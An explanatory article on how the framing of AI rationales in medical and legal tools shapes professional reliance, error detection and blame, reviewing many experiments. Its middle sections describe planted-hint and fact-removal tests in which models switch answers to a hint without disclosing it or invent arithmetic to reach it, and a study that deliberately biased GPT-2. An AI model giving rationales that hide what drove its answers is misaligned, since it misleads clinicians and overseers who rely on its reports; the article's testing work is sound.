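# How the framing of AI explanations changes professional reliance and blame

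## AI rationales, framing, reliance and blame

AI tools for doctors and lawyers usually display a rationale, which is text beside the answer meant to explain or support it. A diagnostic tool may list the symptoms that fit a disease, and a legal research tool may set out the cases behind its reading of a statute. The interface's designers choose the rationale's heading, how firm its wording is, which facts it includes, how it is laid out on the screen and when the user sees it. Together these choices make up the framing. They can affect whether a professional acts on the answer, whether they notice a mistake in it, and whom people blame if a patient or client is harmed. Much of the difficulty arises because a current language model can give a convincing rationale that does not show what produced the answer.

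In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The hospital's AI tool processes her record and displays "Pulmonary embolism likely", meaning a blood clot has probably lodged in an artery of her lung. The tool then gives three sentences of support, which the vendor could put under any of three headings.

| Model's reasoning | Suggestion | Evidence |
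|---|---|---|
| Her heart rate is 112. She had a knee replaced three weeks ago. Her left calf is swollen, which points to a clot in the leg that could have travelled to the lung. | Her heart rate is 112. She had a knee replaced three weeks ago. Her left calf is swollen, which points to a clot in the leg that could have travelled to the lung. | Her heart rate is 112. She had a knee replaced three weeks ago. Her left calf is swollen, which points to a clot in the leg that could have travelled to the lung. |

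The doctor gets the same facts each time. The heading, or label, changes only what the vendor claims about them.

### What a vendor claims with each label

"Model's reasoning" is a claim about how the model reached its answer. It means that the heart rate, the operation and the calf led the model to the clot, and a rationale is faithful if this is true. "Evidence" is a claim about the patient. It means that the three facts are true and make a clot more likely. This claim doesn't depend on how the model worked, and a colleague could have written the same sentences. With "Suggestion", the vendor makes neither claim and only presents the answer as advice that the doctor may accept or reject.

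Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Suppose the three facts are correct and do point to a clot, but the model's answer came from an order for a lung scan that a triage doctor had already placed. The sentences are then good evidence, but they misstate the model's reasoning, and the doctor may count the tool as a second opinion when it has only repeated the triage doctor's suspicion. Now suppose the model did use the knee operation, but a clerk had typed the wrong year for an operation that happened long ago. "Evidence" is then false, even though "Model's reasoning" is true. And if the hospital makes doctors justify in writing every departure from the tool, "Suggestion" is misleading even when the evidence is good and the reasoning is reported accurately.

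A rationale can be plausible enough to convince readers and still not be faithful to the process that produced the answer, and readers can't tell from the text alone whether it is. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a "reasoning" display is often based on intermediate text the model generates before its final answer. Generating this text gives the model extra room for computation, but researchers dispute whether the text matches the process that produced the answer. Many users see only a summary by a smaller model, or a status word such as "planning" or "analysing". *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their "thinking", warns in a footnote that neither "thinking" nor "reasoning" implies human-like logic.

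Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and users should stop asking models for user-facing reasons. Their argument is conceptual and uses medicine as its example. It goes further than the clot case requires, because a doctor can check a heart rate and a swollen calf at the bedside whatever went on inside the model. Their objection applies most strongly to the label "Model's reasoning", because the doctor cannot check whether the stated reasons are the ones the model used.

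An AI system can easily call its rationale "evidence" without giving the reader a source to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 chatbot answers from real conversations in which the user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 31.9% of them, the text invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority. Only 1.33% contained a written web address. The answers without one weren't necessarily wrong, and some platforms keep their sources outside the text.

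### Five things an experiment can change

People who buy or design these tools will meet many claims that "explanations" help or harm. Asking what the experimenters changed clears up most of the confusion. They may have changed only the label, as in the table above, or the wording, from "Pulmonary embolism likely" to "Treat for pulmonary embolism". They may have changed the content by adding or removing information, such as a normal blood test result that makes a clot less likely. They may also have changed the format, for instance from a paragraph to a checklist, or the timing, so that the doctor sees the rationale before or after making up her own mind.

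A result about an explanation's label doesn't carry over to its content, or vice versa, because a new label can change what the reader believes about the text, while new content changes what she knows and can check. If doctors catch more errors when the tool displays the blood test, they won't necessarily catch more when it shows only the heading "Evidence" without the test. Two kinds of content can also have different effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citations of sources were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones.

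Experimenters often change several things at once, sometimes for good reasons. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians advice headed "Recommended Treatment", "Options to Consider" or "Options to Avoid". Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions in the "Recommended" group, against 42.9% in the "Avoid" group. But the treatments shown differed along with the headings. The "Recommended" group saw the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death, the "Consider" group saw two or three with low risk, and the "Avoid" group saw up to three with the highest risk. These figures therefore don't show how the same treatment would have fared under a softer heading.

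Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave radiologists different forms of explanation from a language model, including a bare diagnosis and a differential diagnosis (a list of possible diagnoses). These forms differ in both format and content, which makes the effect of either harder to isolate than the effect of timing. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

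In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) varied the label and content of advice separately in an experiment with 222 physicians. The label attributed the advice to either an AI system or a human radiologist, and some X-rays carried a mark showing where the problem lay. In the whole sample, the mark and the AI label were each associated with more accurate diagnoses, although the label's effect was not statistically significant among radiologists or other physicians taken separately. Because all the advice was correct, a physician who simply followed it would score as well as one who thought hard about it, so the experiment can't show whether the mark or the AI label made anyone more careful.

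### Reliance, error detection and oversight

Reliance means acting on the AI's answer. The doctor relies on the tool if she starts a blood thinner because it displayed "Pulmonary embolism likely". She can rely on the tool without saying she trusts it, or say she trusts it without relying on it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who reported more trust in the system used the underlying evidence less. One participant reported checking the AI's claims because of distrust. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

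Overreliance is accepting the tool's answer when it is wrong, as when the doctor accepts the diagnosis of a clot but the woman has pneumonia. Underreliance is rejecting the answer when it is right, as when she does have a clot and the doctor rejects the diagnosis. A framing that reduces one can increase the other. For example, a heading that made doctors suspicious of every answer would protect the patient with pneumonia but endanger the one with the clot.

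*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, defines automation bias as "the uncritical acceptance of automated output". It is one of several causes of overreliance. A doctor who examines the calf and rereads the chart but still wrongly accepts an AI's suggestion of a clot has overrelied, even though she checked. Experiments tend to measure the outcome and infer the cause. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which had 44 participants, physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, while those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3%. The errors clearly did harm, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether physicians didn't check the bad advice or checked it and found it persuasive. A designer would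 want to treat those two problems differently.

Error detection means noticing that an answer or its rationale is wrong. A rationale can be wrong even when the answer is right, so the doctor may spot that the knee operation was years ago and still correctly treat for a clot. She may also miss the wrong date because she already agrees with the diagnosis. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports this pattern in a study where researchers inserted flaws into chains of reasoning. Participants who agreed with the model's answer were less likely to find the flaw. Detection was also low when the flaw was an omission. In the clot case, that would be a rationale that leaves out the normal blood test but contains only true sentences.

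Human review of AI answers is meaningful oversight only if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to catch wrong answers, and does catch them. Hospitals and vendors often say that a human reviews every answer, but a doctor with two minutes and no access to the surgical record cannot oversee much of the process.

### Blame and liability

Suppose the doctor accepts the diagnosis of a clot, the woman turns out to have pneumonia, and the blood thinner causes a serious bleed. Her family may blame the doctor, the hospital, the vendor or all of them. Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault for a harm, and anyone can make it on whatever grounds they choose. Liability is legal responsibility for the harm, which a court decides by law. In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the legal standard and that this caused the injury. So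 the family may still blame a doctor the court clears. A hospital may also have to pay for an employee's negligence even when nobody blames its managers.

However, jurors bring their own judgements of fault into the courtroom, and they can compare the doctor's decision with the tool's answer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. By labelling the advice "Suggestion", the vendor tells the doctor that she may set it aside, but a jury may later fault her for doing so.

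### What researchers have tested on professionals

No known experiment has shown clinicians or lawyers the same rationale under the headings "reasoning", "suggestion" and "evidence". Some experiments have tested a related kind of label, which tells the reader where the advice came from.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is an early study but still the cleanest of these on doctors. The researchers showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and the researchers attributed it either to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower under the AI label, but their diagnoses were no more or less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of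 the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received it. Similarly, in a more recent randomized study of internal medicine faculty, reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), the physicians adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist.

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) found that the source of a test result can change decisions as well as opinions. In the study, 372 Danish primary care physicians judged how likely invented patients were to have a urinary tract infection. Each physician then saw a positive or negative result, either from a familiar dipstick test or from an AI tool. Both tests were described as detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one. A positive result from either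 should therefore double the odds of infection and a negative one should cut them to a third, so a physician who starts at 50% should move to about 67% or 25%. Physicians adjusted their estimates 41% less for the AI than for the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI. They also prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, which suggests that underreliance affected treatment. None of those who explained in writing how they had weighed the AI's result mentioned liability. The comparison is not quite a pure label test, because physicians in the AI group also read a description of the tool and the data it used.

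The best experiment on how an AI label alone affects error detection involved teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade and told them that either a person or an AI had assigned it. When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human one. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's account of the same work, reports that more than 1,300 teachers took part and that the younger and more technologically confident among them were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Nobody seems to have tested whether clinicians respond the same way to a false alarm about a clot, which could be the medical equivalent of a harsh grade.

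The direct evidence on lawyers is more limited. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) found that lawyers rated legal documents lower when they were labelled as AI-written, and that they complained more about the language than about correctness. These are ratings, and the X-ray experiment suggests that ratings are an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) found that some judgements of fairness and trust also changed with the term used for the system.

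None of this shows how a doctor would treat the same three sentences about a swollen calf under the heading "Model's reasoning" rather than "Evidence". Research on reasoning displays is closest in subject, but it tends to vary something other than the heading. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), for instance, varies how much reasoning is visible in a hiring task, but not what that reasoning is called. A buyer who hears that one heading is safer than another should ask whether the vendor has tested both on the same text, with some of the AI's answers wrong.

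## Find out whether the rationale shows what drove the answer

The doctor in the clot case couldn't tell from the three-sentence rationale whether the model had used the swollen calf or had only picked up the triage doctor's order for a lung scan. Someone with access to the tool can test this by deleting the order from the record and running the tool again. If "Pulmonary embolism likely" disappears, the order was probably driving the answer, and a rationale that left it out was unfaithful. In most tests of faithfulness, the tester likewise changes part of the input, sees whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the rationale mentions what changed it.

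A rationale can show what drove an answer without listing every calculation inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require only that it identify the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model generates before answering.

### Plant a hint

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One concerns a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside.

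1. The tester asks for a diagnosis and a short rationale. The right answer is option A, Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that affects both immunity and pigment.
2. She asks again with one line added: "Hint: the correct answer is B." Option B is leukocyte adhesion deficiency, another immune disorder, which wouldn't explain the silver hair.
3. She compares the answers. If the model still picks A, the hint had no visible effect and the rationale has nothing to disclose. If it switches to B, the hint is the likely cause, since nothing else in the question changed.
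4. After a switch, she reads the new rationale. It passes if it mentions the hint. If it argues for B from the infections alone, it fails, however sensible it sounds.

Wrong hints changed most of the answers from all three models in the study.

| Model (2025) | Correct, no hint | Correct, wrong hint | Answers that changed | Rationales mentioning the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 72% | 0% |
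| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 82% | 0% |

Medical records are full of hints, such as a referring doctor's guess or an order for a scan. A model trained to follow instructions understandably gives weight to them, but a doctor would want to know when one had settled the answer. Afolabi and colleagues counted mentions of the hint with a keyword search, which matched their own reading in spot checks but could miss a subtle acknowledgement. None of the rationales mentioned the hint when it was right, either, but right hints changed only 9% to 14% of answers, so most of those omissions were harmless.

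Earlier tests also found that rationales left out what had influenced the answer. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the rationales never mentioned the arrangement. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The position trick seems to have become less effective since then. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a version of it, their three models wrongly chose the favoured position at most 2% of the time. A buyer shouldn't assume that a new model has the same weaknesses or strengths as an old one.

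Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They also point out that a good result applies only to the hint. A model could report every planted hint and still misreport how the swollen calf affected its answer.

### Remove or change a stated fact

A tester can also remove a fact that the rationale cites and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with 150 exam questions and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two medical models. In one case, a newborn girl had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts in support. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the small jaw and cleft palate, but changed when they removed the heart defect. Three of the five removals changed the answer.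 Across all the questions and models, only 23.3% of removals did. In a similar test by Afolabi and colleagues on their own three models, about 10% did.

These numbers probably make the rationales look worse than they are. Suppose a human colleague diagnoses the clot from the heart rate, the knee operation and the calf. She would probably keep her diagnosis if any one of the three were missing, so a tester who removed them one at a time would conclude that she had used none of them. The test can also fail to remove a fact. In their printed example, Afolabi and colleagues black out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that the boy has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

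The same problem affects the most striking result from Bolla and colleagues. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 21.2% of the time when the model was right and 39.8% of the time when it was wrong. They take this as a sign that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. But an answer supported by several clues is more likely both to be right and to stay the same when one clue is removed. Some of the changes in OpenBioLLM's answers may also have been due to chance, because this medical model gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs with nothing removed.

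Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time while sharing only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This is a reason not to treat a second AI's agreement on an answer as confirmation of the first one's rationale. It is weaker evidence that the models reasoned differently, because a single model's cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% between runs.

Changing a fact gives a clearer result than removing it, because a rationale should at least describe the case the user entered. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, took a question about preventing acute mountain sickness and replaced "acute" with "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still discussed acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug. They made many similar edits to severity, age, sex and whether a symptom was present. In the 11 models whose rationales they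 could read, the rationale did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same 72.9% of the time. Two clinicians who reviewed a sample found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of cases. Leaving the edit out of the rationale may also have been acceptable where the new detail made no difference. But describing the wrong disease is not acceptable, and a doctor can catch that error by comparing the rationale with the chart.

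Xu and colleagues also shortened, reordered and altered the rationales and let the models continue from there, but accuracy hardly changed. They call text that doesn't drive the answer "decorative", and distinguish it from unfaithful text, which misdescribes what drives the answer. A decorative rationale can still help a doctor check a diagnosis, as a textbook page might.

A model's dependence on its written steps varies with its training and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports tests of 16 models on sentiment and mathematics. Most general-purpose models did not use the steps they wrote, but some models that developers had trained to reason by rewarding good outputs did. Xu and colleagues saw no such benefit in two reasoning-tuned models on medical questions. One possible explanation, discussed by Barez and colleagues, is that a model needs to write out its steps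 only when it finds the problem hard. If so, exam questions that a model finds easy may understate how much it would use its rationale in a difficult clinical case. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls the removal test by Afolabi and colleagues the closest thing yet to a clinical solution, but notes that the test is small and covers only multiple-choice questions.

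### Test the text that users will see

A vendor that builds on another company's model may not have the full reasoning to test. Anthropic tells developers that they get a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field, but "never the raw chain of thought". According to an older version of Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide, the model that summarizes the reasoning is different from the one that answers.

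A doctor may be reading one model's summary of another model's reasoning. Suppose the full reasoning includes the sentence "A scan is already on order, so a clot is likely", and the summary mentions the patient's calf but omits the scan order. The summary would fail a faithfulness test that the full reasoning would pass. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research suggesting that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output. A vendor's good result on the full reasoning therefore doesn't show that the three-sentence summary on the hospital's screen is faithful.

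### Whether readers notice

*Critical or Compliant?* is the most detailed study here of how readers handle flawed rationales. Its 800 online participants each saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI's moral judgement and the rationale for it. The researchers left some rationales intact and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in the others. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. The table also splits the results by whether the AI's judgement matched the label in the benchmark that supplied the situations.

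| Planted error | Flagged, overall | Flagged, judgement matched | Flagged, judgement didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Participants flagged 15.5% of the sound rationales. An omission raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, compared with more than 50 for a contradiction or an invention. Participants flagged more omissions when the judgement didn't match the benchmark, but false alarms rose even more. A doubtful answer seems to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling an incomplete rationale from a complete one.

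Participants who missed a planted error agreed with the AI almost as much as those who saw a sound rationale, averaging 4.08 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale. Those who spotted the error averaged 3.30. The researchers couldn't assign people to notice errors, so some of this gap may come from people who disliked the judgement and went looking for a flaw. In rationales that six models produced without any planted mistakes, omissions were the most common error.

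The researchers also varied the wording to change the rationales' tone. Confident versions used phrases like "definitely" and "it is evident that", while hedged versions used "might" and "perhaps". Participants flagged 40.5% of the confident rationales, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones, but their stated trust hardly differed between tones. The percentages appear to include sound rationales, so the lower rate for confident ones may partly reflect fewer false alarms.

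An unfaithful rationale typically leaves out the real cause of the answer. In this it resembles an omission, the error that readers in the study missed most, which suggests that doctors would miss it too. The study's omissions were missing premises in moral arguments, which a careful reader could find by comparing the argument with the picture. The clot rationale gives a reader even less evidence of the hidden cause, because it is a complete argument for a clot whether or not the scan order drove the answer.

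When the answer is wrong, the hidden cause may leave traces in the rationale. A rationale for leukocyte adhesion deficiency has to leave out the boy's silver hair or explain it away, and a doctor who knows the two diseases may object. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received the hint "the answer is 4" with a trigonometry problem and invented arithmetic to arrive at 4. Readers are fairly good at catching inventions. A hidden cause is hardest to notice when the answer is right. A right answer may do the patient no harm, but its rationale can still mislead a doctor who counts the tool as a second opinion.

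Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested more directly whether people can identify causes in a model's text. They showed 80 graduates a model's reasoning about simple maths problems, with one sentence marked. Participants had to choose, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal would change the marked sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In one question the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which few readers would pick out as important. The cause was always one of the choices, and a cause that the text never mentions should be even harder to identify. But links between sentences in a maths problem are very different from the influence of a scan order on a diagnosis.

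None of these experiments tested whether doctors can tell what drove an answer. Afolabi and colleagues recruited five physicians and ten laypeople, but showed them the models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum rather than the hinted rationales. Across the three models, the physicians' average scores ranged from 3.49 to 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy and from 2.98 to 4.19 for completeness. The laypeople's trust scores differed little between models, ranging from 3.83 to 3.98. The physicians could distinguish better answers from worse ones, but they wouldn't be able to tell from an answer's accuracy and completeness whether it came from the symptoms or from a hint.

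### What to ask a vendor to show

Buyers can't count on users to spot an unfaithful rationale, so someone has to test for it before the tool reaches them. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents reasoning text as an explanation should publish faithfulness tests with it, although they leave open which tests to run and what result is good enough. A buyer could reasonably ask for the following:

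- **The origin of the text.** The vendor should state whether users see the answering model's own reasoning, a summary of it, or a rationale generated after the answer.
- **A planted-hint test on realistic records.** For a hospital, the hint could be a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter. For a law firm, it could be a partner's note that a clause is unenforceable. The vendor should report how many answers changed and how many of the rationales for those answers mentioned the hint.
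- **Removed and changed facts.** Testers should remove related facts together as well as singly, and check whether the rationale still describes a detail they have changed.
- **Repeat runs with nothing changed.** Without these, nobody can tell an effect of the test from the model's ordinary variation.
- **New results after each update.** This includes updates to any model that writes the summaries.

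Some vendors may offer a second AI model as a checker instead. In *Critical or Compliant?*, models told to look for omissions caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound rationales. A checker that reads only the rationale also cannot identify a cause that the text leaves out. A vendor with no test results has little basis for using the heading "Model's reasoning".

Good results would show that the rationale reports what drove the answer, but the answer could still be wrong. Claude's rationales mentioned the wrong hint in 51 of the 100 questions. In 80% of those, the answer followed the hint, the same rate as when the rationale did not mention it. A doctor reading the rationales that mentioned the hint would at least know what to distrust. A faithful rationale would help her less with the clerk's mistyped date for the knee operation, because it would repeat the mistake and she would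 have to open the surgical record to find it.

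## Choose between an instruction, a suggestion and a description

The wording of the tool's answer may affect whether the doctor opens the surgical record. The answer can be an instruction, a suggestion or only a description of what the software found. A contract-review tool for lawyers can use the same three forms.

| Wording | Clot case | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Start a blood thinner now. | Delete clause 14. |
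| Suggestion | Consider a blood thinner, or a scan first. | Consider deleting clause 14 or capping the liability in it. |
| Description | Heart rate 112, recent knee replacement, swollen left calf. | Clause 14 puts no limit on your client's liability. |

These versions differ in content as well as firmness. The instruction names a treatment but no findings, so the doctor has to look for the reasons, while the description gives her the findings and leaves her to work out the treatment. Most experiments on this choice also varied content and firmness together, and they tested doctors and nurses rather than lawyers.

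### Recommendations and flags on a crisis hotline

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious hotline, each about a man in a mental health crisis, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or white and whether the summary said he was Muslim.

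Some participants received no AI advice. The rest received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to favour the police more often for Black or Muslim men, which took only 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag that read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the flag groups saw no flag.

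The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 20% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 means they would call in about 41%.

| Odds of calling the police | Clinicians, recommendation | Clinicians, flag | Non-experts, recommendation | Non-experts, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man compared with white man, biased AI | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
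| Muslim man compared with no religion mentioned, biased AI | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Biased AI favoured police, compared with medical help | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Unbiased AI favoured police, compared with medical help | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for Black or Muslim men. Both groups did when they saw biased recommendations, but the difference was not detectable when they saw biased flags, apparently because they gave the flags little attention.

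However, the flags also weakened the unbiased model's influence. Clinicians still followed its flags to some extent, but non-experts showed no clear response. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have rejected the biased model's flags because they indicated a need for police unreasonably often. The researchers measured disparities and adherence to the advice, not whether each decision was right, so we can't tell how much good advice the flag groups failed to follow.

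The evidence that flags reduced the AI's influence is stronger than the evidence that they removed racial disparities. For clinicians using the biased AI, the 95% confidence intervals for adherence don't overlap: 1.81 to 4.40 with recommendations and 0.57 to 1.33 with flags. The intervals for the difference between Black and white men overlap widely, at 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags. The flags also carried less information, because participants in the recommendation groups got advice on every call, while those in the flag groups often saw nothing.

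*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites this result as the reason for showing doctors predicted outcomes instead of recommended treatments. But a later experiment suggests the opposite.

### When firm advice did better

Sivaraman and colleagues expected less prescriptive advice to help physicians resist a poor recommendation. They chose six complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in which their AI often did badly. A panel of five specialists decided which treatments were optimal. Physicians shown a "Recommended Treatment" made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, clearly better than the 42.9% for those shown "Options to Avoid". The rate was 47.9% with "Options to Consider" and 47.1% without AI. None of the groups with AI differed significantly from the group without it.

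If physicians had always followed the recommended treatment, they would have chosen optimally only 31.8% of the time. They did better, partly by modifying the recommendation. For example, a physician might accept the recommended amount of fluid but adjust the drugs that raise blood pressure. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a treatment close to the recommended one were far more likely to choose optimally than those who chose one further away. A single definite plan may be easier to correct than a list.

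Physicians also showed signs of overreliance. They chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the same treatments without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The softer headings had similar problems. Physicians shown "Options to Consider" moved towards the listed treatments whether the list was good or bad, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." When "Options to Avoid" gave poor advice, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

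The two experiments may disagree because they involved different kinds of decisions. People answering the hotline had two choices, so they could only accept or reject the advice, while the sepsis physicians had 14 to 16 and could accept part of it. If that explains the disagreement, an instruction is riskier for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give a blood thinner, than for a treatment plan that a doctor can adjust.

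Softer wording does not guarantee careful checking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside a category suggested by a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not test firmer wording for comparison.

### Add a recommendation to a description

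A tool can also describe the findings before making a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 trauma-care providers from six health systems. Participants listened to reports on 12 injured patients and had limited time to decide whether each needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

Participants had no AI support for three patients. For another three, a display collected the findings as the report went on and marked the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same display added a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end of the report. The experiment therefore changed content and timing as well as wording. The AI was simulated, a quarter of its recommendations were wrong, and participants knew that it could make mistakes.

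| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Participants did better with the full display than with no AI, but the experiment doesn't show that adding the recommendation helped more than the information alone. In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, participants had moved on before it appeared. Only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation. After a wrong one, two answers changed to wrong and one changed to right.

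It is also hard to credit the recommendation with the whole improvement, because even participants who settled on their final answer while the report was still playing did better in the recommendation condition. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% with information alone, although the displays had been identical up to that point. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers sorted the answers, since anyone who corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation no longer counted as having answered early.

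The recommendation didn't measurably slow anyone down: Mastrianni and colleagues found no difference between the conditions in the time to a first or final answer. Waiting for enough information to make a good recommendation does take time, though. In about half of the decisions, participants gave their first answer after hearing the vital signs but before hearing the examination findings. An early recommendation is more likely to be wrong, but if it comes later, the team may have already started treatment.

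Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of overriding one. Participants had fewer concerns about the information display, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". That confidence could be a problem, because a description can steer people too. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, argues that descriptive systems don't provide neutral information. In the clot case, a display that left out the normal blood test would give the doctor a one-sided picture.

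### Stress the cost of ignoring the advice

A designer can keep the advice the same and change the reason given for following it. *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Cabitza, 2027) tested three wordings on 52 obstetric nurses, using 15 clinical scenarios. One stressed what the nurse stood to gain by following the advice, another stressed what could be lost by ignoring it, and the third was neutral. For the clot, these might be "Treatment now can prevent another clot", "An untreated clot can kill her" and "These findings fit a clot".

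Nurses were more accurate with either slanted wording than with the neutral one. Stressing the cost greatly increased appropriate reliance, but often also increased automation bias. Only the abstract is public so far, and it gives no effect sizes.

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose a warning makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, they would accept 180 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones per 1,000 patients. The benefit would disappear if each extra wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good. With a tool that is right 75% of the time, the numbers would be 150 and 50, and three times as much harm would cancel the benefit.

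These numbers are invented, but they show why a vendor should report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. A warning about untreated clots also doesn't help the doctor tell whether this patient has one. It can be equally persuasive whether the AI's answer was based on the scan order or the swollen calf.

### Name the source or add an explanation

The older experiments on X-rays give little support for using an "AI" label to make professionals more careful. In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but they made just as many mistakes. Each physician received two wrong pieces of advice, and only 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected both.

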